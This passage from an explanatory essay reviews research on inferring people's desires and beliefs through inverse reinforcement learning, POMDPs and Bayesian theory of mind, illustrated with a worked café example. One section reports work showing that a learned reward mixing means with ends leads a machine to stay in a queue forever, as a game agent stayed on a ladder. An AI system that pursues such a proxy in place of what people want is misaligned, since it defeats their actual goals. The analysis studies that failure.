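because both sides add up the same four rewards. If each day she wants were better than each day she doesn't, the left side would be larger. "Always move in the same direction", on a grid, fails for a similar reason.

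Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward function. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or reports that there is none.

But memory helps here too, because if the afternoon state records what Maya drank in the morning, one point for a different drink expresses her desire exactly. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. Their result therefore applies to rewards on a given set of states, and many of the examples no longer hold if the modeller can enlarge the state.

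An observer may not realise that the reward needs to depend on history, because a Markov reward can still fit the behaviour she has seen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Suppose Maya wants one coffee and one tea each day, and happens to have coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. IRL can fit this perfectly by concluding that she likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. If the café runs out of coffee one morning and she has tea instead, the fitted reward predicts tea again in the afternoon, but Maya will have coffee.

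### Desires that depend on more than what happens

Skalse and Abate used a stricter standard, requiring a reward function to rank all policies correctly and not only identify the best. They chose it because the best policy is often impossible to find in complex environments, so the ranking of the others matters. They then examined attitudes to risk, combinations of several objectives, and desires about what is possible.

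Suppose one café reliably serves coffee worth 5 to Maya, and another serves coffee worth 11 but is closed half the time. The second has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the first. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total reward. The square root gives the reliable café an expected value of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ and the other $0.5 \times \sqrt{11} \approx 1.7$. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, no second reward function can reproduce the effect of the concave function. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their totals differ only by rescaling and shifting. If Maya chooses the reliable café, an observer who assumes that she maximises expected reward will have to infer that the second coffee is worth less than 10 to her.

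Adding memory can also fix this, if the state records how much Maya has accumulated so far. Skalse and Abate allow an exception of this kind for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history. They object that constructing the reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment.

They prove that a single reward can express several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose Maya cares about health and pleasure, and judges a policy by whichever has the lower expected total. A life of exercise gives her 10 health and 0 pleasure, a life of cake gives her 0 health and 10 pleasure, and tossing a coin between them at the outset gives her an expected 5 of each. She therefore ranks the coin toss highest, because its lower total is 5 rather than 0. Under any single reward, however, the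 value of the coin toss is the average of the other two values, so it can't exceed both. This is true even if the reward can depend on what she has had so far. I doubt many people have exactly this desire, though. Someone who wants both health and pleasure presumably wants both in the life she ends up with, and a reward that depends on what she has had so far could express that.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* suggests using several rewards at once.

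The 2023 paper proves that every set of deterministic policies has some combination of Markov rewards that characterises it. For Maya's two breaks, one reward could count coffees and another could count teas, and an acceptable day would score one on each.

Desires about what is possible are harder to express as a reward. Maya may want to stay where she could get back to the office within ten minutes, even on days when nobody calls her back. Skalse and Abate call such desires modal. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express them, for example by penalising every street that is too far away. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. If a bridge closes, some streets that used to be close enough no longer are, but the learned reward still doesn't penalise them. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task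 can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that suits them all.

People also care about what they would do in situations that never arise. Maya may want to be someone who would return a lost wallet, though she never finds one. But a reward function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this point about an example from Abel and colleagues.

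### Desires as expressions and programs

Instead of a table of numbers, a model can infer an expression that generates them. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues build desires from simple goals and the connectives And, Or and Then, with a prior that favours shorter expressions. Their model can distinguish "bakery then café" from "bakery and café", even though a walk to the bakery and then the café satisfies both. If the two orders take equal effort, someone who wants both places in any order will visit the bakery first half the time, while someone who wants the bakery first will do so every time. Before the prior is taken into account, one bakery-first walk therefore favours the ordered desire by two to one, and a second makes it four to one.

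Like the model, the participants in their experiment favoured the ordered desire after one walk, and more strongly after two identical ones. However, the researchers asked them only about the three desires that the model ranked highest for each of the 19 displays. The close fit therefore shows that people's judgments of those desires matched the model's, but not that people would have come up with the same desires themselves. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues expect that people also use other connectives, such as If, Any and Not.

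Programs can express much more. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 of the games into a small programming language. Each program describes what has to happen, in what order, and for how many points. An interpreter modelled on reward machines then calculates the score from a recording of someone's play.

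The researchers also wrote a program that generates new games, and 100 other people rated a selection. Ratings of generated games of the same broad types as the human ones didn't differ significantly from ratings of the human games on any of seven measures. Generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human-likeness. This is good evidence that the language suits the games people invent, but weaker evidence about desires in general, because the instructions required a game with a score. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school".

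Inferring such a program from behaviour is a separate problem. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) had people invent goals for a game in which they launch a ball at bins, boxes and conveyor belts. Participants wrote down each goal and its scoring, then demonstrated it at least six times, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to do. The researchers collected 394 goals and used 354 for inference.

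For each candidate goal, Davidson and colleagues' method simulates every combination of 100 power settings and 360 angles and scores the results. It then blurs the scores slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule. It picks the candidate that makes the demonstrated shots most probable. The method chooses from a supplied list that includes the right answer, and it has no prior over goals. The researchers set aside the open-ended problem, in which the observer must also come up with the candidates.

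### What the richer vocabulary costs

The number of candidates grows quickly as expressions get longer. With three places and three connectives, there are 3 expressions that name one place, 27 that name two and 486 that name three, if places can repeat and we count expressions with the same meaning separately. In favourable conditions, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly. If 486 candidates started out equally likely and every observation favoured the right one by two to one over each rival, nine observations would make it about as probable as all the others together. The computation still grows with the number of candidates the observer considers, because she has to work out what someone would do under each one.

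A person's behaviour often fits more than one desire. If the café is nearer than the bakery, "café" and "café or bakery" predict the same walk every day, so even a year of watching Maya won't show which she wants. The colleague needs to see her on a day when the café is closed or out of her way. A detour can reveal a desire quickly. In Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' displays, an actor who twice went only to the farthest place left a single plausible explanation.

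Jara-Ettinger concludes that an observer needs strong prior knowledge of which rewards people usually have and which ones matter in a given context. In the bedroom games, the five most common program structures accounted for almost half of all occurrences, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. This suggests that a prior based on common goals would help the observer with many people but mislead it about someone with an unusual goal.

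### Coffee for the meeting

An expression can match the route a person takes and still misdescribe the desire behind it. Suppose Bob wants to cook breakfast, so he goes to the grocery store and then to his kitchen. "Store then kitchen" describes what he does, but he doesn't care about the order. He goes to the store because he needs ingredients, and he would go straight to the kitchen if his flatmate had already bought them.

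The difference between means and ends is central to the argument of de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, about how an observer can predict desires that someone has never shown. Most people have never had the chance to run from a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want one there. We infer it from other things that the stranger presumably values, such as health. On his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other outcomes:

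$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose Maya has a meeting at four and wants to be alert for it. Being alert is worth 20 to her and not being alert 0. She thinks that her chance of being alert is 0.9 with coffee and 0.5 without, and she doesn't enjoy the taste. Then

$$V(\text{coffee}) = 0 + 20 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 8$$

Sam simply likes coffee, so for him $r(\text{coffee}) = 8$ and the impact is zero. Today both he and Maya will walk three steps to the café. If the meeting is cancelled, Maya will stay at her desk, but Sam will still go. If a shop starts selling caffeinated mints, Maya will probably be interested, even though she has never seen one. A table that contains only "coffee: 8" can't distinguish Sam from Maya, and it has no entry for mints.

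De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL makes this mistake. In his example, an algorithm may infer from a woman's decision to get a flu shot that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and then it can't infer that she wants to avoid the flu. The criticism is fair for a model whose states end with the shot. But the MDP already separates reward from value. If catching the flu is one of the states, the planner can derive the value of the shot from a reward for staying healthy. He accepts that reinforcement learning has the necessary tools in its world models. He argues for using them on philosophical grounds, with support from neuroscience, but doesn't test an algorithm. His argument also leaves open how an observer should treat habits, such as Maya continuing to buy coffee long after the meetings have stopped.

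### Can a learned reward keep means and ends apart?

Getting this wrong can be costly, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with an example that has three states. We can adapt it to a café that rarely opens. While Maya waits, the reward is 0, and at each step there is a 1% chance that she can join the queue. Queueing has a reward of −1. From the queue she can move on to a coffee worth 100, after which she goes back to waiting, or she can stay in the queue as long as she likes. If she always moves on, her average reward is

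$$\frac{0.01 \times (100 - 1)}{1 + 2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.97 \text{ per step}$$

The queue is unpleasant, but its long-run value, measured relative to waiting, is about 97, close to the 99 for the coffee. If a machine learns a reward function that is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value, the queue's reward rises from −1 to about 1.9. Staying in the queue forever then earns 1.9 per step, while getting coffee whenever possible earns about 1.0. A machine that maximises the learned reward will therefore never leave the queue, and it will earn −1 per step under Maya's true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

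They also show how the mixing can arise. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. If people also consider where each clip is heading, a clip that ends in the queue looks good to them. When all the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the long-run values, up to a constant, and treats them as rewards. Earlier researchers had used learned rewards to train a program on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and it climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues give the same explanation for this behaviour. They caution that real learned rewards probably won't be an exact mixture of reward and value.

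IRL from demonstrations has an advantage here, because the observer sees Maya leave the queue. If the queue were worth 1.9 to her and she planned well, she would stay. With the coffee's reward fixed at 100 and waiting at 0, her leaving implies that the queue is worth less than about 0.99. That rules out the worst mistake, but the observer might still settle on 0.5, which predicts Maya's behaviour perfectly at this café. If the chance of joining the queue then falls to 0.1% per step, getting coffee whenever possible earns only about 0.1 per step on the learned reward, and a machine that uses this reward will stay in the queue for 0.5 per step. So a learned reward can match every demonstration and still value the means enough to go wrong elsewhere. Whether observing more behaviour could always expose such errors is part of the wider problem of different rewards fitting the same data.

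The advantage also depends on seeing the end as well as the means. If the colleague's model includes the four o'clock meeting, and she watches Maya on days with and without one, she can work out that Maya drinks coffee to stay alert. If the model covers only what happens at the café, she has to assign the reward to the coffee itself.

A false belief can have the same effect even when the model includes the meeting. Suppose the café has switched to decaf and Maya hasn't noticed. An observer who knows about the switch, and assumes that Maya knows too, can't explain her drinking coffee as a way to stay alert. The observer therefore infers that she likes coffee, gives it a reward of its own, and might bring her another decaf. To discover that Maya wants to be alert, the observer has to consider what she believes is in the cup.

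## How do existing algorithms infer what a person believes?

Most IRL algorithms don't infer beliefs, because the actor in an MDP always knows the state. If she acts on a false belief, the algorithm has to treat the action as a mistake or as evidence of some other desire.

On the morning when the left café has closed without Maya knowing, it is three steps to her left and the other café is five steps to her right. She is set on having a coffee, and each step has a reward of −1. She walks three steps left. If the state records that the left café is closed, each of those steps takes her further from the only coffee available, and the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ gives each a probability of 0.12. The probability of all three is $0.12^3$, or about 0.0017. If she instead simply likes being at the left end of the street, each step has a probability of 0.88 and all three together have a probability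 of 0.68, about 400 times as high. Unless the observer's prior makes this preference at least 400 times less likely than an ordinary wish for coffee, the algorithm will infer that Maya likes being at the left end of the street rather than that she wants coffee.

If Maya believed the café was open, the three steps would also have a probability of 0.68, and the observer wouldn't have to assume the strange taste. To consider this explanation, the observer needs a model in which Maya's belief can differ from the facts.

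### The belief update

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, define the POMDP by adding three things to the MDP:

- a set of observations $Z$, the things the actor might perceive;
- an observation function $O(s', a, z)$, the probability of perceiving $z$ on arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$;
- an initial belief $b_0(s)$, a probability for each possible starting state.

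After each action and observation, the actor updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, z) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(z \mid b, a)}$$

The sum predicts how the world may have changed since the last step. The observation function then raises the probability of states that fit what she perceived and lowers the rest. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief summarises everything she has done and perceived, so a policy can map beliefs to actions without keeping the whole history.

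Suppose that after one step to the left, Maya can see whether the café's awning is out. It is out 90% of the time when the café is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. She left her office 60% confident that the café was open, and now she sees no awning. The café doesn't change while she walks, so only the observation matters:

$$b'(\text{open}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.16$$

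Suppose coffee from the left café is worth 10 to her, coffee from the right café is worth 7, and she can give up at any point for 0. She is two steps from the left café and six from the right one. Continuing to the left café is worth $10 \times 0.16 - 2 = -0.4$, and turning round is worth $7 - 6 = 1$, so she turns round.

An observer who knows these values and can see the awning can use Maya's turn to infer how confident she was when she set out. If she makes no mistakes, she would have kept going with any confidence above 30%, so she must have started with less than 77%. She also wouldn't have gone left with less than 38%. Her original confidence was therefore between 38% and 77%.

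The lower limit would be 50% if she couldn't check until she reached the door. Between 38% and 50%, she goes left only because she will soon be able to look and can still turn back. Her reward function includes no reward for finding anything out. Baker and colleagues note that their POMDP model explains much information-seeking in this way, though it doesn't separately represent a goal such as "to see whether the café was open", which is how people might describe what she wanted.

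### Inferring beliefs, desires and percepts together

The model that Baker and colleagues published in 2017 is called Bayesian theory of mind. The observer imagines many possible actors, each with a different initial belief and different utilities, and works out how probable the observed path would be for each of them. For a single action $A$, the calculation is

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\, \Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\, \Pr(P \mid S)\, \Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

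Read from right to left, the product starts with the observer's prior over the actor's initial belief $B_0$, desires $D$ and situation $S$. The next factor represents what the actor perceives in that situation, which is everything in unobstructed view in any direction. The actor then updates its belief to $B_1$ and plans an action with the softmax rule. For a longer path, the observer repeats the belief update at each step.

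The student who walked past the Korean food truck shows why the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. From his office he can't see the far parking spot, which may have the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He could rank the three trucks in six ways and believe any of three things about the far spot, which makes 18 combinations. Suppose he is certain of his belief, makes no mistakes, and minds the walk only a little.

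He walks past the Korean truck, so he must believe that the far spot has a truck he likes better. Six combinations of belief and preference fit, three in which he expects the Lebanese truck and three in which he expects the Mexican one. He then sees the Lebanese truck and goes back, so he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese. Only one combination is left, in which he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and expected to find the Mexican truck. If the far spot had been empty, all six would still have fit after he went back. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, the observer could have ruled out only those six, leaving twelve. Participants' ratings followed the same pattern. When the far spot was empty, participants did not distinguish between the Mexican and Lebanese trucks, and when he went straight to the Korean truck, their ratings were less definite.

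The actual model uses probabilities instead of these certainties. It assigns a probability to each combination in a grid of candidate beliefs and utilities, and an action that is unlikely under a combination lowers that combination's probability without ruling it out.

### How well the model predicts people's judgements

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues varied the trucks present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path. This produced 78 scenarios, of which they analysed the 73 that made sense as a rational actor's behaviour. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot.

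In the second experiment, 176 participants inferred the actor's percepts, meaning what he must have seen. They saw his path but not the three food carts around it. They knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. In one scenario, he saw the cart in the north, went to look at the one in the west, and returned to the north. Participants overwhelmingly judged that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. He had left the northern cart to look for something better, then returned without checking the east. He could have known that the east had nothing better only if he had found the Afghani cart closed in the west.

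Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. TrueBelief is an MDP, so the actor always knows where the trucks are. NoCost gives the actor no penalty for walking. MotionHeuristic does not represent mental states, and predicts people's ratings from movement towards or away from each place, with weights fitted to those ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings in scenarios left out of the fitting.

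| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief can't predict ratings of false beliefs, and it is also worse at predicting desires. If the student knew that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot, an observer can infer very little from his walk there and back about how much he wants Mexican food.

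The full model and MotionHeuristic predicted the belief ratings about equally well (0.78 against 0.77). Baker and colleagues point out that the heuristic's predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation within either, and that they had to fit it separately to each experiment, using 10 weights for the first and 48 for the second. The better argument for the full model is that a single account of perception, belief and planning predicted all three kinds of judgement.

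The 0.91 for desires also mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The scenarios belong to seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07). Belief ratings varied more with the exact layout, and the correlation for them was 0.28.

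In the first experiment, the display marked the area that the student could see, so participants didn't have to work out his view. All the participants were adults, so the results don't show at what age children can make these inferences. The researchers also don't claim that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once. Someone might first infer the student's desires from his whole path, without assuming anything about his beliefs, and then infer what he must have believed.

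### Actors who have beliefs of their own

The student was a triangle on a screen and had no true belief to recover, so the correlations measure only agreement with observers. Engineers and neuroscientists who use POMDPs want to infer what a real agent believes.

Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's method to POMDPs. Their observer knows the states, actions, observations, transition probabilities, observation function and initial belief, and has to find the reward function that makes the actor's policy optimal. One of their examples is a telephone system that talks to callers but sometimes mishears them. Engineers can estimate how often it mishears by counting errors in recorded conversations. They can't measure the reward function this way, so they adjust by hand how much it rewards a successful call and penalizes a failed one or asking the caller to repeat something.

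An actor can hold infinitely many beliefs and follow infinitely many policies, so the observer can't check that the observed policy beats every alternative at every belief. Choi and Kim represent the policy as a small diagram in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. They compare the policy with slightly altered versions of itself, at beliefs the actor would reach. In their example with two nodes, two actions and two observations, the simplest approach requires 16 altered versions, and theorems about POMDPs reduce the number to 4.

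This is IRL for an actor with beliefs, but the observer doesn't infer the beliefs. The observer calculates them with the update formula, using the initial belief, the observation function and a record of what the actor perceived. Because the actor's starting probabilities and her understanding of the evidence are correct, she can be wrong through bad luck but not systematically. When Maya is 90% sure that the café is open, for example, she will be right nine times out of ten in the long run. This rules out a settled false belief, such as thinking that the decaf has caffeine in it.

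Other methods assume the observer knows less, but they don't always allow for the actor having false beliefs. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino, 2012) estimates an unknown environment from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the expert knows the true model and acts optimally. If Maya walks left, the observer infers that the café is probably open. This inference is reasonable when Maya is well informed, but wrong if the café has closed without her knowing. *Task-guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and Lennon, 2021) addresses the case where the expert and the learner have different information.

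Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the actor's model is correct. They call an actor rational if it acts optimally according to its own model of the task, whether or not that model is right. The observer has to find three groups of parameters together:

$$\theta = (\theta_r, \theta_t, \theta_o)$$

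One method represents an actor by parameters $\theta$, which describe its rewards, how it thinks the world changes, and how reliable it thinks its senses are. The method first trains neural networks to act well across the whole range of possible parameters, so that they can supply the action an actor with any given $\theta$ would choose. It then adjusts $\theta$ until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The result includes an estimate of what the actor believed at each moment.

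The test case is a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A target called a firefly flashes briefly on a textured plain. The animal has to steer to where it was, judging its own movement from how the ground streams past, and gets a reward if it stops close enough. Suppose an animal regularly stops short. It may think it is moving faster than it is, or it may not consider the last part of the journey worth the effort. Ordinary IRL can consider only the effort explanation, while inverse rational control can compare the two.

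Daptardar and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with known parameters, using a one-dimensional version of the task with three actions and a two-dimensional version. In both, they recovered the parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. The test shows that the method works when the actor belongs to the family of models under consideration. They note that a good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to that family.

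### False beliefs about how the world works

Maya can also be wrong about what her actions do. Economists have long allowed for this. According to Ruiz-Serra and Harré, the economic counterpart of IRL treats the transition probabilities as the decision maker's own expectations about what her actions will lead to. Most IRL algorithms use the real probabilities instead.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) argues that much behaviour that looks poor would be good if the person's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions were true. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, so they may skid on an icy road by driving in a way that would work if the road were as they imagine.

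Suppose Maya is flying a spacecraft in a game and hasn't noticed that the left and right buttons are swapped. She presses left and the craft goes right. An observer who knows neither her goal nor her beliefs can't tell whether she wants to go left and is wrong about the buttons, or wants to go right and understands them correctly. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by first watching people do tasks whose rewards are known. If Maya has been told to fly to a flag on the left and she presses left, the observer can infer that she thinks the left button moves the craft left. When she later flies wherever she likes, the observer can use that belief to infer where she wants to go.

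The algorithm fits a single believed transition model $T_\phi$ to all the training tasks, along with a separate Q-function $Q_i$ for each. It looks for the values that make the recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule, subject to a condition that ties them together:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

The Q-values must be those a person would calculate if she knew the rewards $R_i$ of task $i$ but believed $T_\phi$. In practice, the algorithm allows small violations of this condition and penalises them.

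Even with known rewards, many beliefs can explain the same actions. If there is only one task, the algorithm can explain any button Maya presses by supposing she expected it to take her straight to the flag. Training on several tasks makes this harder, because she can't expect the same press to take her straight to every flag. Reddy and colleagues also try requiring that each outcome she expects be one that some available action could really produce. She can then be wrong about which button does what, but she can't expect a move that no button could make. They note that the algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

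In simulated grid worlds, the method recovered the believed transition models accurately, and it was more accurate when given several tasks or the restriction on outcomes. An IRL algorithm could then learn the simulated user's reward function using the recovered beliefs, but it failed when it assumed that the user knew how the world worked.

The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, which suggests that the players had mistaken expectations. A program then used these beliefs to help the players. For each button press, it worked out where the player expected to go and took the action that would bring them closest to that place in the real game. With the swapped buttons, it would press right whenever Maya pressed left. It doesn't need to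 know her reward function, because she still chooses the destination and it only helps with the next movement.

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs about the controls stay fixed. That's reasonable for someone who still finds the controls awkward after practising for a while, but most beginners would notice the swapped buttons within a few presses and change their beliefs. The method also depends on tasks with known rewards. A researcher can tell a player where to land, but a colleague watching Maya from a window can't set her errands to find out what she thinks about cafés.

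### Learning the reward and the believed dynamics at once

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without the known tasks. They infer the reward parameters $\theta_1$ and the believed transition parameters $\theta_2$ from the same demonstrations, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s; \theta_1, \theta_2) + \lambda \log \hat{P}_{\theta_2}(s' \mid s, a)\big]$$

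The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs together explain what the expert did. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what happened next. $\lambda$ reflects how accurate the observer thinks the expert's beliefs are. At $\lambda = 0$ the beliefs only have to explain her actions, while a large $\lambda$ forces them to agree with the recorded outcomes.

The second term matters because a high reward and an over-optimistic belief can lead to the same choice. Suppose that the coffee machine in Maya's office has worked five times out of ten, and she keeps using it. Coffee may be worth 10 to her, and she may correctly believe that the machine works half the time. Or coffee may be worth only 5.3, and she may believe that the machine works 95% of the time. Either way, each attempt has an expected value of 5, so her choices don't favour either explanation. The ten recorded outcomes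 are about 4,000 times as probable under the accurate belief:

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.95^5 \times 0.05^5} \approx 4{,}000$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the algorithm therefore favours the accurate belief by 4,000 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the ratio falls to $4{,}000^{0.1}$, or about 2.3 to 1, and slight evidence that Maya doesn't care much for coffee would reverse the preference. The observer has to choose a single $\lambda$ for all of an expert's beliefs, even though a high value seems right for a machine Maya uses every day and a low value for one that is new to her. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces the ambiguity to some extent. Whether observing more behaviour could remove it is a separate problem.

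The main finding is that, when $\lambda$ is high, the algorithm keeps the believed dynamics accurate wherever there are demonstrations, and elsewhere moves them towards the worst case for the program learning to imitate the expert. This makes the program cautious in unfamiliar situations. In tests with MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots and other moving bodies, the method outperformed the best existing algorithms that learn from recorded data alone.

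This is good evidence that the method produces capable programs, but poor evidence that it recovers beliefs. The comparison measured how well the learned policy performs, and the most successful assumption was that the expert has few false beliefs. The pessimism would also be an odd thing to attribute to a person. Maya may never have walked down a side street because she had no reason to, not because she believed something terrible would happen there. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe another approach that estimates the reward, the real transition probabilities and the actor's beliefs about those probabilities as three separate sets of parameters. This at least avoids using one model to represent both the street and Maya's beliefs about it.

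### One missing fact

Even when these methods recover the right belief, they attribute far more to the actor than people do, and the difference grows quickly with the number of relevant facts. Maya's colleague says only that she doesn't know the café is closed. A belief in a POMDP gives a probability to every possible combination of the relevant facts. If ten yes-or-no facts are relevant to Maya's coffee, such as whether each café is open and whether the kitchen machine works, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Since their probabilities add up to 1, the belief consists of 1,023 free numbers.

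The experiments with food trucks didn't face this problem because the student's belief about the far spot covered only three possibilities, so two numbers were enough to specify it. A belief about the carts covers 24 possible worlds and takes 23 numbers to specify. If an observer considers only probabilities in steps of one tenth, there are 66 possible beliefs about three worlds and about 93 million about 24 worlds.

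One way to use fewer numbers is to assume that Maya treats the ten facts as independent, so that each needs only one probability. But people know that facts are connected. If Maya hears that there's a power cut in the street, she should become less confident about both cafés and the kitchen machine, and a model with ten separate probabilities can't represent that connection.

Jara-Ettinger suggests that people solve the problem by assuming that another person's beliefs about the immediate situation are mostly the same as their own, then looking for the few differences that matter. An IRL algorithm could do likewise, starting with its own model of the world and considering small changes to it. For ten yes-or-no facts, 56 hypotheses differ from the algorithm's model on at most two facts (one with no differences, 10 with one and 45 with two).

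We can apply this to Maya's three steps to the left. Her colleague knows that the café has closed and thinks there is a 5% chance that Maya hasn't heard. The steps are about 400 times as probable if she hasn't heard as if she has. This raises the odds that she hasn't heard from 1:19 to about 21:1, so the colleague becomes 95% sure that Maya thinks the café is open. The colleague doesn't have to consider what Maya believes about the kitchen machine.

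Jara-Ettinger offers this as a direction for research, and two problems remain. First, changing one fact often requires changing others. If Maya thinks the café is open, she presumably also thinks somebody is behind the counter. Second, the observer needs to know which differences are worth considering, and according to Jara-Ettinger, the only way to tell whether a belief matters is to test whether it does.

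The observer's own ignorance also makes it hard to infer what someone believes. In Jara-Ettinger's example, you are waiting for a friend in a coffee shop and she doesn't come. You wonder whether she has lost track of time or got the date wrong. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and realise that she is probably waiting there because she also forgot that there were two. Until you remembered the second branch, you couldn't have reached this explanation by making small changes to your own picture of the world.

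People usually express such a difference in a sentence. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) evaluate sentences about belief against a probabilistic model of the actor. With ten facts, "she thinks the café is open" could mean that Maya gives the 512 states in which the café is open a total probability above some threshold. "She knows it's open" would also require the café to be open. An observer can therefore report one fact about Maya's belief without listing 1,023 numbers.

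This approach makes a belief easier to describe, but the observer still needs a model of the whole belief to evaluate the sentence. The approach could be combined with Jara-Ettinger's proposal for how to find the belief. The observer could look for a small difference between her own beliefs and Maya's, then express it as a sentence.

### Features the actor can't perceive

An observer can also go wrong before inference begins, by describing the world with features that the actor can't perceive. Ruiz-Serra and Harré give the example of a blind person who finds their way down a street by touch and hearing, while an observer may infer their destination from visual features. Most IRL algorithms use features chosen by the observer, with no guarantee that the actor perceives them.

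Sometimes the mismatch does no harm. Suppose the pedestrian goes to a bakery every morning and recognises it by the smell. An observer who identifies the bakery by its sign will predict the destination correctly, because the sign and the smell are at the same door. But one morning the ovens are off, so the pedestrian doesn't recognise the bakery and walks past. The observer's model predicts a stop because the sign is still there, and the observer may conclude that the pedestrian didn't want bread that day.

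More data from ordinary mornings won't correct the model, since the sign and the smell always occur together, but knowing that the pedestrian is blind would. Ruiz-Serra and Harré suggest that future algorithms choose features according to the type of actor, as a form of perspective-taking. They also suggest that the priors in Bayesian methods could supply knowledge about the actor, which here would let the observer rule out the sign before seeing the pedestrian move.

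In a POMDP, knowledge about what an actor can perceive naturally belongs in the observation function. Baker and colleagues assume that an actor perceives everything in its line of sight. If their model were applied to a blind pedestrian, it would assume that the pedestrian knows about a silent van parked twenty metres ahead, and then treat walking towards the van as a mistake or a preference. A suitable observation function would depend on what the pedestrian can hear, smell and touch from each place. Daptardar and colleagues' method can learn how reliable an actor thinks its senses are, but someone first has to decide which senses to include.

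Even with a correct model of the actor's senses, the observer rarely knows what the actor perceived at a given moment. Choi and Kim assume the observer has a record of the actor's observations. Without one, Daptardar and colleagues fill in the most probable observation for each state. If sensory errors are equally likely in either direction, this amounts to assuming that the actor always perceived the state accurately. An animal that briefly misjudged its speed and steered accordingly will then appear to have steered badly for no reason.

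Sighted people also see different things from different places. Maya's colleague, at an upstairs window, can see over a parked lorry to the closed café. If the colleague's model doesn't account for the lorry blocking Maya's view, it will imply that Maya can see the café is closed and is walking there anyway.

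## Can behaviour alone separate beliefs from desires?

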